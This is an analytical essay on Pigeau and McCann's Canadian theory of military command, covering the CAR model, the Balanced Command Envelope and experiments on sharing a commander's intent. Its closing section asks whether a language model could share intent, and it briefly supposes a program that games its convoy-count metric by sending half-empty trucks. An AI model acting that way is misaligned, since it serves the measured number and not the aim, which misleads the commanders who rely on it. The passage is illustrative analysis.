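The phrase "necessary to accomplish the mission" is a problem if taken strictly. An act is then necessary only if the mission would not have succeeded without it. No act in a failed mission meets that test, so nobody on the losing side of a battle would have commanded. The raid on Dieppe failed, so nothing done in it would count as command, including Haggard's attack. The test can also exclude acts in a successful mission, because if either of two plans would have taken the hill, neither was strictly necessary.

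Pigeau and McCann cannot mean this, because they warn that the mission may fail if command cannot recognise new behaviour in the adversary, which implies that command can fall short. They also leave "necessary" out of their definition of the verb, where to command is to creatively express will "to accomplish the mission". The phrase is best read as stating a purpose: the person acts in order to accomplish the mission, whether or not they succeed. MacKinnon's test allows this too, because an adaptive idea has to address a problem but need not solve it. "Necessary" could instead refer to an amount, as much creative will as the mission requires. That would explain why a routine supply run calls for little command and an ambush on the way calls for a great deal, but nothing else in their article supports this reading.

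Reading the phrase as a purpose does not settle the case of an officer whose orders no longer make sense. Josefsson and colleagues cite the German army regulations of 1933, which require a decision to take account of circumstances that have made the mission obsolete. An officer who finds the hill empty and goes after the enemy on the next one has dropped the written task. This counts as command only if the mission includes the purpose behind the task. Rules about hospitals and civilians required the same broad reading.

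Another difficulty is that creativity has no stated threshold. If taking a new route home from work counts as creative, it is hard to name anything a soldier does that doesn't. Even a rifleman correcting his aim has to deal with a gust of wind that no instructor described. The example of working to rule makes this worse, because it shows that rules never cover a job completely and that everyone who does a job properly adds something of their own.

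Pigeau and McCann partly concede this when they say that most acts combine commanding and controlling. The distinction is then between aspects of an act, and acts can be sorted only roughly, by which aspect dominates. This is enough to say that Haggard was commanding and that a clerk filing casualty returns is not, but not to settle a close case. Pigeau and McCann refer to research on assessing creativity but adopt no scale, and one may be hard to find. In *Developing Creative Leaders*, a thesis on creativity in the Canadian forces, Stewart (2019) warns that definitions of creativity are fluid and that people adapt them to the environment under discussion.

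The test also depends on whose knowledge counts. Suppose a recruit who has never read the manual on river crossings works out the prescribed method alone and under pressure. Under the model, this should probably count as commanding because the recruit was not following a procedure, even though an instructor would recognize a standard crossing.

### Authority and command concepts

American doctrine includes creativity and will in command, but ties both to authority. In US Army doctrine, according to an article from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), the art of command requires "the creative and skillful exercise of authority". A 2017 piece from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, reproduces the Marine Corps Manual's list of the attributes of command. They include precedence over everyone commanded, the authority to inspect and discipline, and the power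 to enforce the commander's "official will" through directives. Subordinates carry out that will, which belongs to the holder of the post, whereas in the Canadian model the mission depends on subordinates' own wills.

Some of the dissatisfaction with definitions based on authority comes from outside Canada. In *The Anatomy of Command and Control*, a paper from the British defence laboratory Dstl, Niven (2021) quotes NATO definitions that had scarcely changed since 1988. He objects that putting authority at the centre leaves out other relationships that might be useful and largely excludes non-military partners. A general can't give orders to an aid agency, for example, but may need to work with one. Niven proposes defining C2 by its purpose, which he takes to be keeping collective action purposeful, coherent and effective.

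*Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, presents a rival theory that keeps the legal definition and adds an account of the commander's thinking. A command concept is a commander's vision of a coming operation, which informs the decisions made during it. Ideally, it covers what the force is to accomplish, what the enemy is trying to do, how the clashes are likely to go, which signs would show that the concept is wrong, and what to do if it fails. Concepts nest, so that a squad leader's serves the platoon leader's, and so on up to the theatre commander.

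The verdicts in the last two columns below follow from the wording of the American definition and the RAND theory, which were not written with these hard cases in mind. The Canadian verdict on the mutineer depends on the wider reading of "the mission".

| Case | Canadian model | American legal definition | RAND theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifleman decides when to fire | Commanding | Not command, as there are no subordinates | Below squad leader, the lowest level it names |
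| Platoon commander relays an order unchanged | Controlling | Command | Useful if it conveys the concept faithfully, but the platoon commander needs a concept too |
| Lone pilot finds another approach | Commanding | Not command | A vision of the operation, but nobody to convey it to |
| Haggard organises an attack | Commanding | Doubtful, as he had neither rank over Berthelot nor a known assignment | A concept without clear authority |
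| Battalion commander follows the right procedure | Mostly controlling | Command | Sound if the procedure serves the concept |
| Sergeant leads a mutiny | Commanding | Not command | A concept without lawful authority |

The RAND theory is easier to apply to failed operations than the Canadian definition. Builder and colleagues ask separately whether a concept was sound, whether the commander expressed it fully, and whether the C2 system supported it. They find that Montgomery's concept for Market-Garden, the airborne operation in the Netherlands in 1944, was clear but structurally unsound, and that he ignored correct intelligence. They can reach this judgment without deciding whether his acts were "necessary" to a mission that failed. But their list of what a good concept contains omits resolve. Unlike the Canadian definition, it does not distinguish a general with an excellent vision who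 loses heart on the second day from one with the same vision who perseveres.

The two theories also disagree about battles in which senior commanders said little. According to Builder and colleagues, neither Heinz Guderian at Sedan in 1940 nor Harold Moore at Ia Drang in Vietnam in 1965 had a clearly expressed concept, and both relied on doctrine and training. Under the RAND theory this is a deficiency, although Guderian broke through. In Canadian terms doctrine and training are control, and good control may have left captains and sergeants plenty of room to command. The six battles can't show which theory is right, because Builder and colleagues chose them to illustrate different combinations of good and bad concepts and inferred an ideal concept where no explicit one existed. They described the work as a preliminary exploration.

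The two accounts differ most on when command happens. In the extreme case that Builder and colleagues describe, the concept is so sound, and subordinates understand it so fully, that the commander could leave before the fighting starts without affecting the outcome. Any information the C2 system then has to carry during the battle is a sign that the concept was faulty, incomplete or badly conveyed. In the Canadian model, command continues to involve inventing, starting and stopping things until the mission ends, so if the commander left, the people still on the field would have to do this.

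## Competency, authority and responsibility

If everyone in a force can command, a general must differ from a recruit in something other than the bare ability to do so. Pigeau and McCann define command capability as a person's potential for the creative expression of will, and they propose that it has three dimensions: competency, authority and responsibility. The initials give the CAR model its name. The dimensions are the axes of an abstract space in which every member of a military has a position.

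The dimensions match fairly well what the definition of command requires. Competency includes creativity, authority provides much of the opportunity to use it, and responsibility provides the motivation. But opportunity can also come from chance, as it did for Private Haggard at Dieppe.

### Four kinds of competency

The competency dimension covers physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skills. A lieutenant in charge of a checkpoint where an angry crowd has gathered on a winter night would need all four. Staying alert and upright for ten hours takes physical competency, which includes strength, health, endurance and fine motor skill. Working out what the crowd wants, and what will happen if the barrier opens, takes intellectual competency. If a stone injures one of the soldiers, the lieutenant needs emotional competency to control fear and anger and keep the incident in proportion.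 Interpersonal competency allows the lieutenant to talk to the crowd, the soldiers, a colonel on the radio and a television crew without losing the trust of any of them.

Militaries test physical and intellectual aptitude at recruitment and develop both for years afterwards. According to Pigeau and McCann, they put much less effort into emotional and interpersonal competencies, which matter just as much for command. The article gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because it is easier to time a run or mark an exam than to assess empathy.

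The model has no rule for combining the four kinds of competency. A brilliant, athletic officer who panics under fire would get a respectable score if overall competency were the average of the four, but would be nearly incompetent if it were only as high as the weakest. Pigeau and McCann ask how the factors in command capability should be weighted, but they propose no weights.

### Legal and personal authority

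A commander's authority determines how far the commander may act, over whom, and with what resources. Legal authority comes from a formal agency outside the military, usually a government. In Canada, its two main sources are the National Defence Act and the Queen's Regulations and Orders. Legal authority gives a military powers that no company has, including the power to enforce obedience among its members and to knowingly send them into danger.

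The people around the commander grant personal authority informally, usually without saying so. It grows with reputation, experience and example. Pigeau and McCann quote the American general Matthew Ridgway, who thought it raised soldiers' spirits to see "the Old Man up there" in the snow and mud with them. Professional skill earns some of this authority, but ethics, courage and integrity give it a more lasting basis.

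Command works best with both formal and personal authority. A major whom nobody in the unit knows can give valid orders, but Pigeau and McCann expect such command to be limited and rigid because it rests on formal mechanisms alone. Simón Bolívar relied heavily on personal authority to unite disparate South American groups against Spain. Pigeau and McCann think command that relies on personal authority can be flexible, though perhaps also arbitrary and idiosyncratic.

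Legal and personal authority also change at different speeds. A colonel who leaves a battalion after several years to command a brigade gains legal authority in a day but loses much of their personal authority, because the people who granted it are still in the battalion. A single number combining the two might hardly change, although the colonel's position has changed a great deal. The competency and authority axes are not independent, since skill earns personal authority, and good training therefore increases both.

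### Accepting responsibility

In the Canadian model, responsibility is the degree to which a person accepts the legal and moral liability that comes with command. It has two components. Extrinsic responsibility is the willingness to be held accountable by both the superiors who assign legal authority and the followers who grant personal authority. Intrinsic responsibility is the obligation a person feels towards the mission without anyone demanding it.

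Extrinsic responsibility differs from accountability because it depends on the subordinate's own attitude. Pigeau and McCann say that superiors can write down a subordinate's accountabilities, but that extrinsic responsibility is not in place until the subordinate accepts them. Suppose a captain takes over an ammunition depot and signs a list of everything for which its commander must answer. The captain is now accountable, since superiors can investigate and punish the captain if shells go missing. But if the captain signed without reading the list, regards it as a formality, and would blame the storekeeper for any loss, the captain has no extrinsic responsibility.

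Their wording invites readers to confuse extrinsic responsibility with accountability, because they introduce it as "the obligation for public accountability" before denying that the two are synonymous. Day, summarising the 1999 paper, explains it as accountability that results from legal authority. On that reading, every officer would acquire extrinsic responsibility automatically with the post, and an officer with great legal authority could never lack it. The model would then leave out much of the danger it is meant to describe, which is that some people accept power and refuse to answer for how they use it. Day also omits accountability to followers.

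Pigeau and McCann consider intrinsic responsibility the most fundamental component because it is the source of motivation, effort and commitment. They associate it with honour, loyalty and duty. They expect it to depend on whether soldiers are volunteers or conscripts, whether civilians support the military, and whether the force upholds the values its members think important.

A person can have much of one component of responsibility and little of the other. An administrator may be ready to answer for every missing rifle without caring much whether the operation succeeds. A zealot may care only about the operation and accept no one's right to ask questions about it. The model has no rule for combining the two components into one level of responsibility, and averaging them would give these very different people similar levels.

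### The four quadrants

Pigeau and McCann hold competency fixed and divide the plane of authority and responsibility into quadrants to show how the two interact. They acknowledge that the line between high and low is arbitrary.

| | Low responsibility | High responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| High authority | Dangerous command | Maximal balanced command |
| Low authority | Minimal balanced command | Ineffectual command |

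Balanced command ranges from minimal, as with a private on guard duty who has little power and little to answer for, to maximal, as with a general who has a large force and fully accepts the liability that goes with it. Pigeau and McCann regard responsibility as the only way a military can guarantee that its members use its extreme power safely. This is an overstatement, since they also count military justice and professional ethics among the ways of restraining command. But no set of rules covers every situation, and in the situations they don't cover, a military depends on officers who are willing to answer for what they do.

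Their example of ineffectual command is General Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. They cite his experience to show the frustration and "perceived ineffectuality" that can occur in peace operations, even though his intrinsic responsibility was extremely high. A commander in this quadrant may lack resources, a clear mandate to act, or both. Such a commander can't accomplish the mission properly, yet may feel responsible for the failure, and so comes under tremendous psychological pressure. Dallaire lacked authority, which only others could give him, so the label is not a criticism of him, though it sounds like one.

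If only authority and responsibility counted, an officer in Dallaire's position could leave this quadrant by caring less, an unwelcome solution that would qualify as minimal balanced command. The competency dimension rules this out, because low authority and low responsibility match the competency of a recruit but not that of an experienced general.

A similar problem can affect a whole level of a force. Sharpe and English reported that many people in the Canadian Forces below the rank of colonel had lost confidence in their superiors. They thought the key factor was an imbalance between the authority field commanders received and the accountability superiors expected of them. More than 25 years earlier, observers had noticed that a new national headquarters centralised authority but left accountability relatively decentralised.

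Whether this amounts to ineffectual command depends on how much responsibility the field commanders accepted. A battalion commander who feels personally answerable for broken vehicles, when only headquarters can order the parts, is in the ineffectual quadrant. One who forwards the complaint without feeling answerable is closer to minimal balanced command. Headquarters may formally hold both officers equally accountable, so its records would not distinguish them.

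Dangerous command is the opposite mismatch, in which a person has significant authority but will not accept responsibility for its proper use. Pigeau and McCann give Hitler, Adolf Eichmann and the 1968 massacre of Vietnamese civilians by American soldiers at My Lai as examples of abuse. They also place automated systems with the power to act in the dangerous quadrant because, in their view, such systems cannot accept responsibility. They warn that the human commander may end up in the ineffectual quadrant. Militaries try to prevent abuse by punishing it. Punishment makes people accountable and may deter them, but it doesn't ensure that they accept responsibility.

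Apart from the phrase about public accountability, neither component of responsibility covers what a commander owes to people outside the force, such as victims. Eichmann, who organised deportations to the Nazi death camps, claimed at his trial that he had followed orders. He may well have felt accountable to his superiors, so he could rate highly on accountability upwards. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 were devoted to their mission and could rate highly on intrinsic responsibility. Eichmann and the hijackers count as irresponsible under the model only because its general definition of responsibility includes moral liability. A researcher who rated the two components separately could therefore miss this moral limit on command.

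### The Balanced Command Envelope

The full model adds competency back. Pigeau and McCann draw the plane of authority and responsibility at low, medium and high competency, and mark a preferred region on each. At low competency, the region lies where authority and responsibility are both low. As competency rises, it moves towards the corner where both are high. Stacking the regions for every level of competency produces a diagonal volume called the Balanced Command Envelope. A military should keep all its members inside this envelope throughout their careers.

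Too much authority and responsibility overwhelms an inexperienced person, and the organisation takes a risk by giving power to someone who cannot yet handle it. Too little bores a capable person. Pigeau and McCann cite Colonel Mike Capstick's observation that Canadian soldiers are older and better educated than those of the Second World War and expect others to respect their expertise, and warn that the Canadian Forces may lose these soldiers if their authority does not rise with their competency.

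Pigeau and McCann give no scale, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each dimension runs from 0 to 10, and a person is inside the envelope if their highest and lowest numbers differ by no more than 2. Positions are written in the order competency, authority, responsibility.

| Position | Difference | What the model would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6, 6) | 0 | Balanced |
| (6, 9, 3) | 6 | Dangerous command |
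| (6, 3, 9) | 6 | Ineffectual command |
| (9, 3, 3) | 6 | A capable person who is bored and may leave |
| (3, 8, 8) | 5 | A willing person whom the job overwhelms |
| (5, 8, 8) | 3 | Slightly outside, perhaps usefully |

The positions (6, 6, 6), (6, 9, 3) and (6, 3, 9) all average 6, so a military that gave each officer one overall score could not tell them apart. The person at (5, 8, 8) might be a captain temporarily doing a major's job. Pigeau and McCann think such an acting position can motivate someone to gain the missing competency and so return to the envelope. They expect trouble mainly from extreme mismatches. The width of the envelope determines when a useful mismatch becomes an extreme one, and in this example the width is an arbitrary limit of 2.

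The example also assumes that authority and responsibility should rise in step with competency. Perhaps they should rise slowly among junior ranks and steeply near the top. If the ideal level of both were the square of competency divided by ten, a person with competency 6 should have 3.6 of each. Then (6, 6, 6) would be 2.4 too high on both and fall outside the envelope, while (6, 4, 4) would fit well. The 2002 article leaves the shape of the relationship as an empirical question.

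Even a straight line requires comparable scales, because a 6 for competency matches a 6 for authority only if somebody has established which amounts correspond. A researcher could do this by adjusting the scales until successful officers came out balanced. But then those officers could not serve as evidence that balance leads to success, because the researcher would have built that result into the scales.

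### Uses and measurement

By 2002, a Canadian defence research programme on command was based on the framework, and an international group from Canada, Britain, the United States and Australia was using it to structure its discussions. Officers at the Canadian Forces College have used the CAR model to assess the national headquarters' structure and consider which competencies future operational commanders will need. Applying the model to a headquarters stretches it somewhat, because an organisation can distribute authority well or badly, but only the people in it can be willing to answer for how that authority is used.

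*Using the Command and Control Framework to Analyse Command Challenges*, which McCann and Pigeau presented with Allan English at a research symposium in 2002, came closest to a test. The Canadian Army's doctrine manual *Command* (2018) lists it among its references. Analysing commanders' difficulties under the framework's headings can show whether the headings are useful, for instance if few difficulties fall outside them. To show that balanced officers command better, researchers would also need to rate officers on the three dimensions and record their performance.

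Researchers would have to rate commanders' competency, authority and responsibility before knowing how their missions turned out. An analyst who already knows that a mission failed can usually find some shortage of authority or competency to explain it. That explanation may be right, as it seems to be for Dallaire, but studying only failures does not show how many successful commanders had the same shortage. Researchers would also need separate measures for qualities that overlap. Emotional competency, for example, includes the toughness to accept the consequences of one's decisions, which is hard to separate from a willingness to answer for them.

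When Pigeau and McCann published the model in 2002, they gave no scale for any dimension, no weights for the components, no width for the envelope, and no comparison between people inside and outside it. They supported it with examples and plausible reasoning about how people react to too much or too little authority. That makes the model a useful checklist for choosing a commander, but it isn't enough to calculate how much authority a particular officer should have.

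### The model in Canadian doctrine

Day proposed making the whole framework capstone doctrine, the highest level, from which the rest of Canadian C2 doctrine would take its principles. He found the existing doctrine disjointed. Most of it was in joint publications, with other parts in leadership manuals and the manuals of the separate services, and it gave no clear guidance on several important topics. Day thought the framework could unify this doctrine because it was coherent and had grown out of Canadian operations, and so suited Canadian culture, national values and military ethos.

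Day derived principles from the framework and used them to judge both the doctrine and the new Canada Command. This could reveal where the doctrine departed from the framework, but it could not test the framework, because he used it as the standard. The argument from culture does not test it either. A framework that feels Canadian may be easier for Canadian officers to accept, but the CAR model describes how people in general respond to power and liability, and suiting one country's ethos does not make that description more likely to be true.

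The army adopted part of Pigeau and McCann's framework. Its manual *Command* acknowledges drawing extensively on their work, and its account of control includes structures and processes that enable command and manage risk. But the manual keeps the NATO definition of command as authority vested in an individual, and adds that people exercise command through the creative expression of human will. Another passage cites their 2002 article and describes command as "the expression of creativity and will of the commander", although the article argued that command does not belong to commanders alone.

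The manual's definitions of authority and responsibility move further from the CAR model. The manual defines authority as the legal right to make decisions and impose one's will on subordinates, which leaves out personal authority. It defines responsibility as something a job, role or legal obligation requires a person to do. By this definition, the reckless captain at the ammunition depot has as much responsibility as a conscientious one, because both have the same duties. An army using only these definitions could describe an officer who neglects a duty, but it would have no word for the willingness to answer for one's authority, which separates balanced command from dangerous command.

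The Department of National Defence's *Pan-Domain Command and Control (PDC2) Concept Paper* (2024) sets out how Canadian forces should conduct C2 across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It is meant to guide the revision of doctrine and is not itself doctrine. It does not mention Pigeau and McCann. It defines C2 as the "authority, responsibilities and activities" of military commanders, and its glossary also repeats, almost word for word, the old NATO definition that begins with a designated commander.

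The paper still covers much of the CAR model's subject matter. It calls for commanders with empathy, adaptability and skill in collaboration, which are mostly interpersonal and intellectual competencies. It treats authorities and delegated decision rights as parts of C2 structures, much as the Canadian model treats the chain of command as control. It states firmly that human decision-makers will remain accountable, even though human cognition will probably be the limiting factor as decisions speed up. But it does not address whether a person's authority matches what that person can do and is willing to answer for. An officer could meet its requirement for human accountability and still be at (6, 3, 9) on the invented scale.

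The single source for all C2 doctrine that Day proposed has not appeared either. The Royal Canadian Air Force still lists its own *Command and Control* manual of July 2018 alongside the army's separate manual from the same year. The air force manual replaced the *Aerospace Command Doctrine* of 2012. Separate manuals can agree, so their existence alone does not prove that the doctrine is still as disjointed as Day found it.

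In *Another Transformation or Real Innovation*, Gagne (2026) finds that the Canadian Armed Forces have persistent difficulty aligning authority, responsibility and force generation (raising and preparing forces), despite repeated reorganisation. One such change, the creation of a joint operations command, improved unity of command and coordination. In the Canadian model, such reorganisation changes control. It can give a commander the authority a task requires, but the commander still decides whether to accept responsibility for using it.

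## Common intent and coordinated action

Pigeau and McCann define C2 as "the establishment of common intent to achieve co-ordinated action". They define command in terms of creative will and control in terms of the structures and processes that serve it, but their definition of C2 mentions neither. Common intent is an aim, including its unstated connotations, shared by the people who must act on it. Action is coordinated when people arrange resources and effort in time and space so that the effects fit together.

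C2 requires a shared intent, so it needs at least two people. A lone fighter pilot can command and use control, but has nobody in the cockpit to share an intent with. A headquarters with inventive officers and excellent procedures still lacks C2 if the officers have different ideas of what the mission is for.

Pigeau and McCann claim that common intent is the main way for a military to achieve coordinated action, especially one that practises mission command. But sharing an aim doesn't guarantee coordination. Two platoons that both want to reach a village by noon can block each other on the only road. Coordination can also happen without a shared aim. In their chapter of *The Operational Art*, Pigeau and McCann mention termites, which build together although each insect responds only to its immediate surroundings.

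Bryant, Blais and Baranski, of the Toronto laboratory where the model began, warn in *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, eds., 2008) that this claim can easily become circular. If C2 is defined as establishing common intent, then more common intent means better C2, whatever happens in the operation. To test the claim, researchers have to measure common intent separately from coordination. In a foreword to the same book, Pigeau and McCann were still asking whether intent belongs to a person or a group, and whether anyone can measure it.

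### What an order leaves unsaid

Suppose a colonel orders a company to keep a mountain road open for relief convoys. The order, and the questions and answers that follow it, are explicit intent. The colonel also assumes the company won't fire on farmers who block the road in protest and will tell headquarters before making a deal with the local militia. These assumptions are implicit intent. Pigeau and McCann compare explicit intent to the tip of an iceberg, because most of what a commander means stays unsaid.

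*Redefining Command and Control*, as Day summarises it, divides implicit intent into three layers. The top layer is personal expectations, which come from a person's own style and experience. The colonel may hate late reports, for example. The middle layer is military expectations, which come from training, doctrine, tradition and ethos. The bottom layer is cultural expectations, such as a society's values and norms. Lower layers have more weight and are harder to change. People feel stress when their layers conflict. For example, a captain who grew up seeing gifts to local leaders as ordinary courtesy, but learned in the army that they are bribes, may feel stress when the militia's leader expects one.

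Bryant and his colleagues find no evidence that the influence of the layers follows such a neat order. Armies are themselves part of a culture, so it is often impossible to assign a belief to one layer. The captain's reluctance to fire on farmers could come from all three. The distinction between stated and unstated intent still holds, because it doesn't depend on the number of layers.

### Four ways of sharing intent

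Pigeau and McCann adapted their account of how intent spreads from Ikujiro Nonaka, who had described four ways of creating knowledge.

| Way | What happens | On the mountain road |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | People exchange explicit intent | The captain asks whether the road must stay open at night |
| Socialization | People absorb each other's implicit intent | Over several months, the captain sees how the colonel treats civilians |
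| Internalization | One person's explicit intent becomes another's implicit intent | After enough training, a rule about civilians becomes second nature |
| Externalization | A person puts implicit intent into words, often through a story or comparison | The colonel describes an earlier convoy that went wrong |

Dialogue requires a common language that both sides know well enough, and a medium that can carry the exchange. Socialization requires long and consistent contact, and people learn most from those who matter to them, such as peers and commanders. Internalization can fail if the commander's conduct contradicts what the commander says. For example, a colonel who lectures on respect for civilians and then praises a driver for forcing his way through a crowd teaches the company to force its way through crowds.

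Implicit intent spreads almost continuously but slowly, so units that meet a week before an operation will share little of it. According to Day's summary, their commander can compensate by stating more of the intent explicitly, or can rely on the units that already share the most implicit intent. An organisation that depends mainly on explicit intent tends to be centralised and suits familiar, well-defined problems. An organisation that shares much implicit intent can leave decisions to lower levels.

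Keith Stewart, another scientist at the Toronto laboratory, argues in *Mission command* (2006) that a decentralised force can draw on implicit intent when explicit direction stops, for instance because a radio link has failed. A centralised force may have too little implicit intent, and then risks inappropriate or uncoordinated action until the link is working again. Building implicit intent takes trust, expertise and broad experience, which no technology can supply on demand. Stewart's argument rests on theoretical scenarios, not measurements of actual forces.

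### Saying what to do and ruling out what not to do

A military can coordinate action by explicit control, using plans, instructions and communication procedures. It can also let people act on their own initiative and hope that the results fit together, which Pigeau and McCann call spontaneous emergent behaviour. They consider the objection that this is too risky for a military. Flocks of birds and schools of fish coordinate without direction, but only after very long evolution, and the arrangements that failed have mostly left no trace. They answer that people can discuss a plan, judge it and agree to fit in with one another, as players do in a game of street hockey. They concede that this proves only that spontaneous coordination is possible, not that it will happen when an operation needs it.

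Pigeau and McCann expect every military to mix explicit control with initiative, because explicit control works reliably in situations that somebody foresaw and initiative works better in the rest. A commander's intent contains both, because its explicit part sets the goal and its implicit part limits how subordinates may achieve it.

The limits matter because an open-ended problem has endless solutions. Pigeau and McCann picture these solutions as a cube divided along three axes: legal or illegal, professional or unprofessional, ethical or unethical. If each division cuts the cube in half, the acceptable corner is one eighth of it. They think the true share is smaller, because bad solutions probably outnumber good ones on each axis. If one solution in five passed each test, and the tests were independent, the share would be one in 125. But the tests overlap, since many illegal acts are also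 unethical, so multiplying their pass rates underestimates the share. Nobody can count the solutions, so the cube only illustrates that a few general principles, taught long before the mission, can exclude many of them.

On the mountain road, the principles rule out shooting the farmers but leave the captain free to negotiate, find a detour or send the convoys at night. The colonel's intent narrows the acceptable solutions further, and it should not come too close to the limits of what is acceptable. An order to keep the road open "at any price" encourages subordinates to do something that neither the army nor society would accept. The principles also have to agree with each other, or a captain may have to choose between a legal solution and an ethical one.

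To study how commanders balance the two, Peder Beausang interviewed 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders with experience of coalition operations. He asked them to graph the effort they put into explaining their intent during a twelve-month operation. Most drew considerable effort for the first four to six months and much less towards the end. Pigeau and McCann suspect that the commanders had gained confidence that subordinates understood them. That is plausible, but the commanders may also have had fewer new things to explain, and the graphs record only the effort they thought they had made.

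### Reasoning ability and motivation

In 2000 Pigeau and McCann held that people reach common intent mainly through dialogue and socialization. By 2006 they thought these were necessary but not sufficient, and added comparable reasoning ability and comparable motivation as further requirements.

Subordinates need reasoning ability because they can't always ask the commander. Two lieutenants who know the same facts and accept the same principles may still reach different conclusions about what to do when a road floods. According to Pigeau and McCann, researchers studying shared knowledge in teams overlooked such differences in reasoning because they had studied small groups of people with similar abilities, such as aircrews and the operations rooms of American warships. Abilities vary much more in a coalition. Pigeau and McCann advise commanders to find out early who reasons well, put those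 people in key posts, and match tasks to ability.

Motivation matters because interpreting an order takes effort. A subordinate who doesn't care about the mission can pretend not to understand the order and do only what it literally says. Information is only part of what coordination requires, and by 2006 Pigeau and McCann were also criticising the idea that large numbers of people would coordinate themselves if they were linked in a network and given accurate information.

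The word "comparable" is misleading in both conditions, because Pigeau and McCann evidently mean that people need enough knowledge, reasoning and motivation. Ten equally unmotivated subordinates have comparable motivation, but they won't achieve much. Their table for diagnosing a unit supports this reading, since it rates each factor as high or low. A unit with high knowledge and reasoning but low motivation has "wasted potential". One with high motivation but little knowledge or reasoning has "dangerous common intent", because zeal without understanding may produce unacceptable solutions. Pigeau and McCann admit that they assert the three factors without empirical justification.

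Pigeau and McCann don't recommend complete common intent, which would require a unit of the commander's clones. The clones would coordinate well but overlook the same things.

### Experiments on passing intent

In *Command Intent*, Stewart reviewed eight studies of how well subordinates understand a commander's intent. The best known is by Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer. Sixteen company commanders wrote orders based on orders from their battalion commanders. Shattuck then gave each company commander two reports of a changed situation and asked how they would respond. He also asked the battalion commanders what responses they expected. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent. After studying recordings of the company commanders explaining their reasoning, the researchers discounted six of the 17, leaving 11, about a third of the total. In three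 of the six, the company commander had decided on something substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines.

These figures may make the subordinates look worse than they were. Stewart (2009) points out in *Mission Command* that the battalion commanders apparently judged whether a response matched the one they had in mind, though a different response might still have been within their intent. He cites Alberts and Hayes, who describe American orders as problem solving, because they lead subordinates towards a particular solution, and British ones as problem bounding. With problem bounding, some of the 15 rejected responses might have been acceptable. In an extreme case from Prussia, a major blamed a tactical mistake on his orders, and Prince Frederick Charles told him that the king had made him a major believing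 he "would know when not to obey".

Written statements of intent give some support to the distinction. The psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 statements that American commanders wrote during exercises. Only eight explained the higher-level goals, while details of the plan took up more than a third of the text. In separate surveys, British and Australian officers rated higher-level goals as more important. But the surveys recorded what officers believed they should write, whereas Klein examined what commanders wrote. The exercises also included no activity by the higher formations whose goals most of the American statements left out.

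Klein also looked for "anti-goals", outcomes the commander wants to avoid, and found them in only five of the 35 statements. Australian officers rated them the least important of eight components, and the British respondents, who made up their own categories, included no equivalent. Commanders evidently rely on their subordinates to know which outcomes to avoid, and Pigeau and McCann depend on that knowledge to keep initiative within bounds.

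An experiment by Andrew Leggatt suggests that that knowledge is greatest in the teams closest to the commander in the organisation. During a multinational exercise with a headquarters spread over several countries, just over 100 participants judged whether statements about the commander's intent were true or false. The commander, an American major-general, chose six statements on each of four days. People in the teams closest to him did best because they were better at recognising false statements; all the teams were about equally good at recognising true ones. Geographical distance made no difference, except that participants in countries where English was not the native language did worse. These participants were as confident as everyone else, although teams that did better were generally more confident.

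Philip Farrell analysed data from the same exercise and found that participants were right about 70 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 24 statements were true. If 17 were true, someone who always answered "true" would have scored 71 percent. Leggatt avoided this problem by using a method that distinguishes between the ability to tell true statements from false ones and a general tendency to prefer one answer.

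In a joint American and Singaporean experiment that used a variant of Leggatt's test, Jeffrey Thomas and his colleagues gave some teams basic tools and others more sophisticated tools that worked together fully. They expected the teams with the sophisticated tools to understand the intent better, but those teams understood it significantly worse. In a later multinational experiment, Farrell found that staff working in one place generally understood the commander's guidance better than staff spread over several, and that understanding improved over the three weeks. But he relied on ratings by observers and participants, and Stewart notes that no validated standard existed for how much common intent is enough.

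### Can software share intent?

A researcher could also give Leggatt's test to a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce suitable replies. The model would receive the commander's order and the 24 statements. If it sorted the statements as well as the staff did, it would have passed the same test of understanding. Whether it would share the commander's intent depends on the three conditions.

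Explicit knowledge is the easiest of these for a machine to handle. A language model can restate an order, answer questions about it and ask for clarification, which is most of what dialogue requires. Implicit knowledge is harder in some layers than in others. The military and cultural layers leave many written traces in doctrine, law and history, and training a program on these resembles internalization. The colonel's personal expectations leave fewer traces, and a written order probably won't fill the gap, because commanders rarely write down what they want to avoid. Externalization could help if the colonel wrote down the story of the convoy that went wrong.

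Socialization is harder because both sides have to learn over time, as when the captain learns how the colonel thinks and the colonel learns what to expect of the captain. The staff can learn a program's habits, but the program learns theirs only if somebody has designed it to keep learning or regularly gives it records of their work. If its makers replace it halfway through the operation, some of what the staff learned about it may no longer hold. Leggatt's best results came from people close to the commander, so a fair test of a program should include plenty of false statements that sound reasonable to an outsider. The test should also compare the program's expressed confidence with its answers, because participants did worse where English was not the native language but were as confident as the rest.

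A program may meet the condition of reasoning ability as well as many staff officers do, or better, but that alone would not make its reasoning comparable to the commander's. Suppose a program that routes the relief convoys finds a legal and safe detour that the colonel would never have considered. A commander who only sets bounds would welcome the detour, while one who expects a particular solution would call it a misunderstanding. If every company used a copy of the same program, the companies would probably interpret orders in much the same way, but they could all be wrong together, like Pigeau and McCann's clones. This can happen among people too. In one scenario of an experiment that Peter Murphy ran with the Australian army, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with each other about the right response but disagreed with their superior.

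Tests of understanding do not measure whether the condition of motivation is met. An enemy intelligence officer who has captured the colonel's order, studied the army's doctrine and followed the colonel's career might sort Leggatt's statements perfectly, then use that understanding of the intent to close the road. Sharing an intent therefore means having the aim as well as knowing it. Whether a machine can have an aim in this sense depends on whether it can have will, which Pigeau and McCann reserve for humans.

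Without settling that, a commander can still ask whether a program reliably acts for the aim. It won't tire of the mission or do the bare minimum out of resentment, but it can follow the letter of its instructions without serving the aim. If its designers score it by the number of convoys that get through, it may send half-empty trucks to raise the number. A captain who did this might be careless or resentful, and the colonel could try to find out which and win the captain over. Pigeau and McCann's remedy for low motivation is leadership. The nearest equivalent for a program is changing its instructions or training, which is a change to control.

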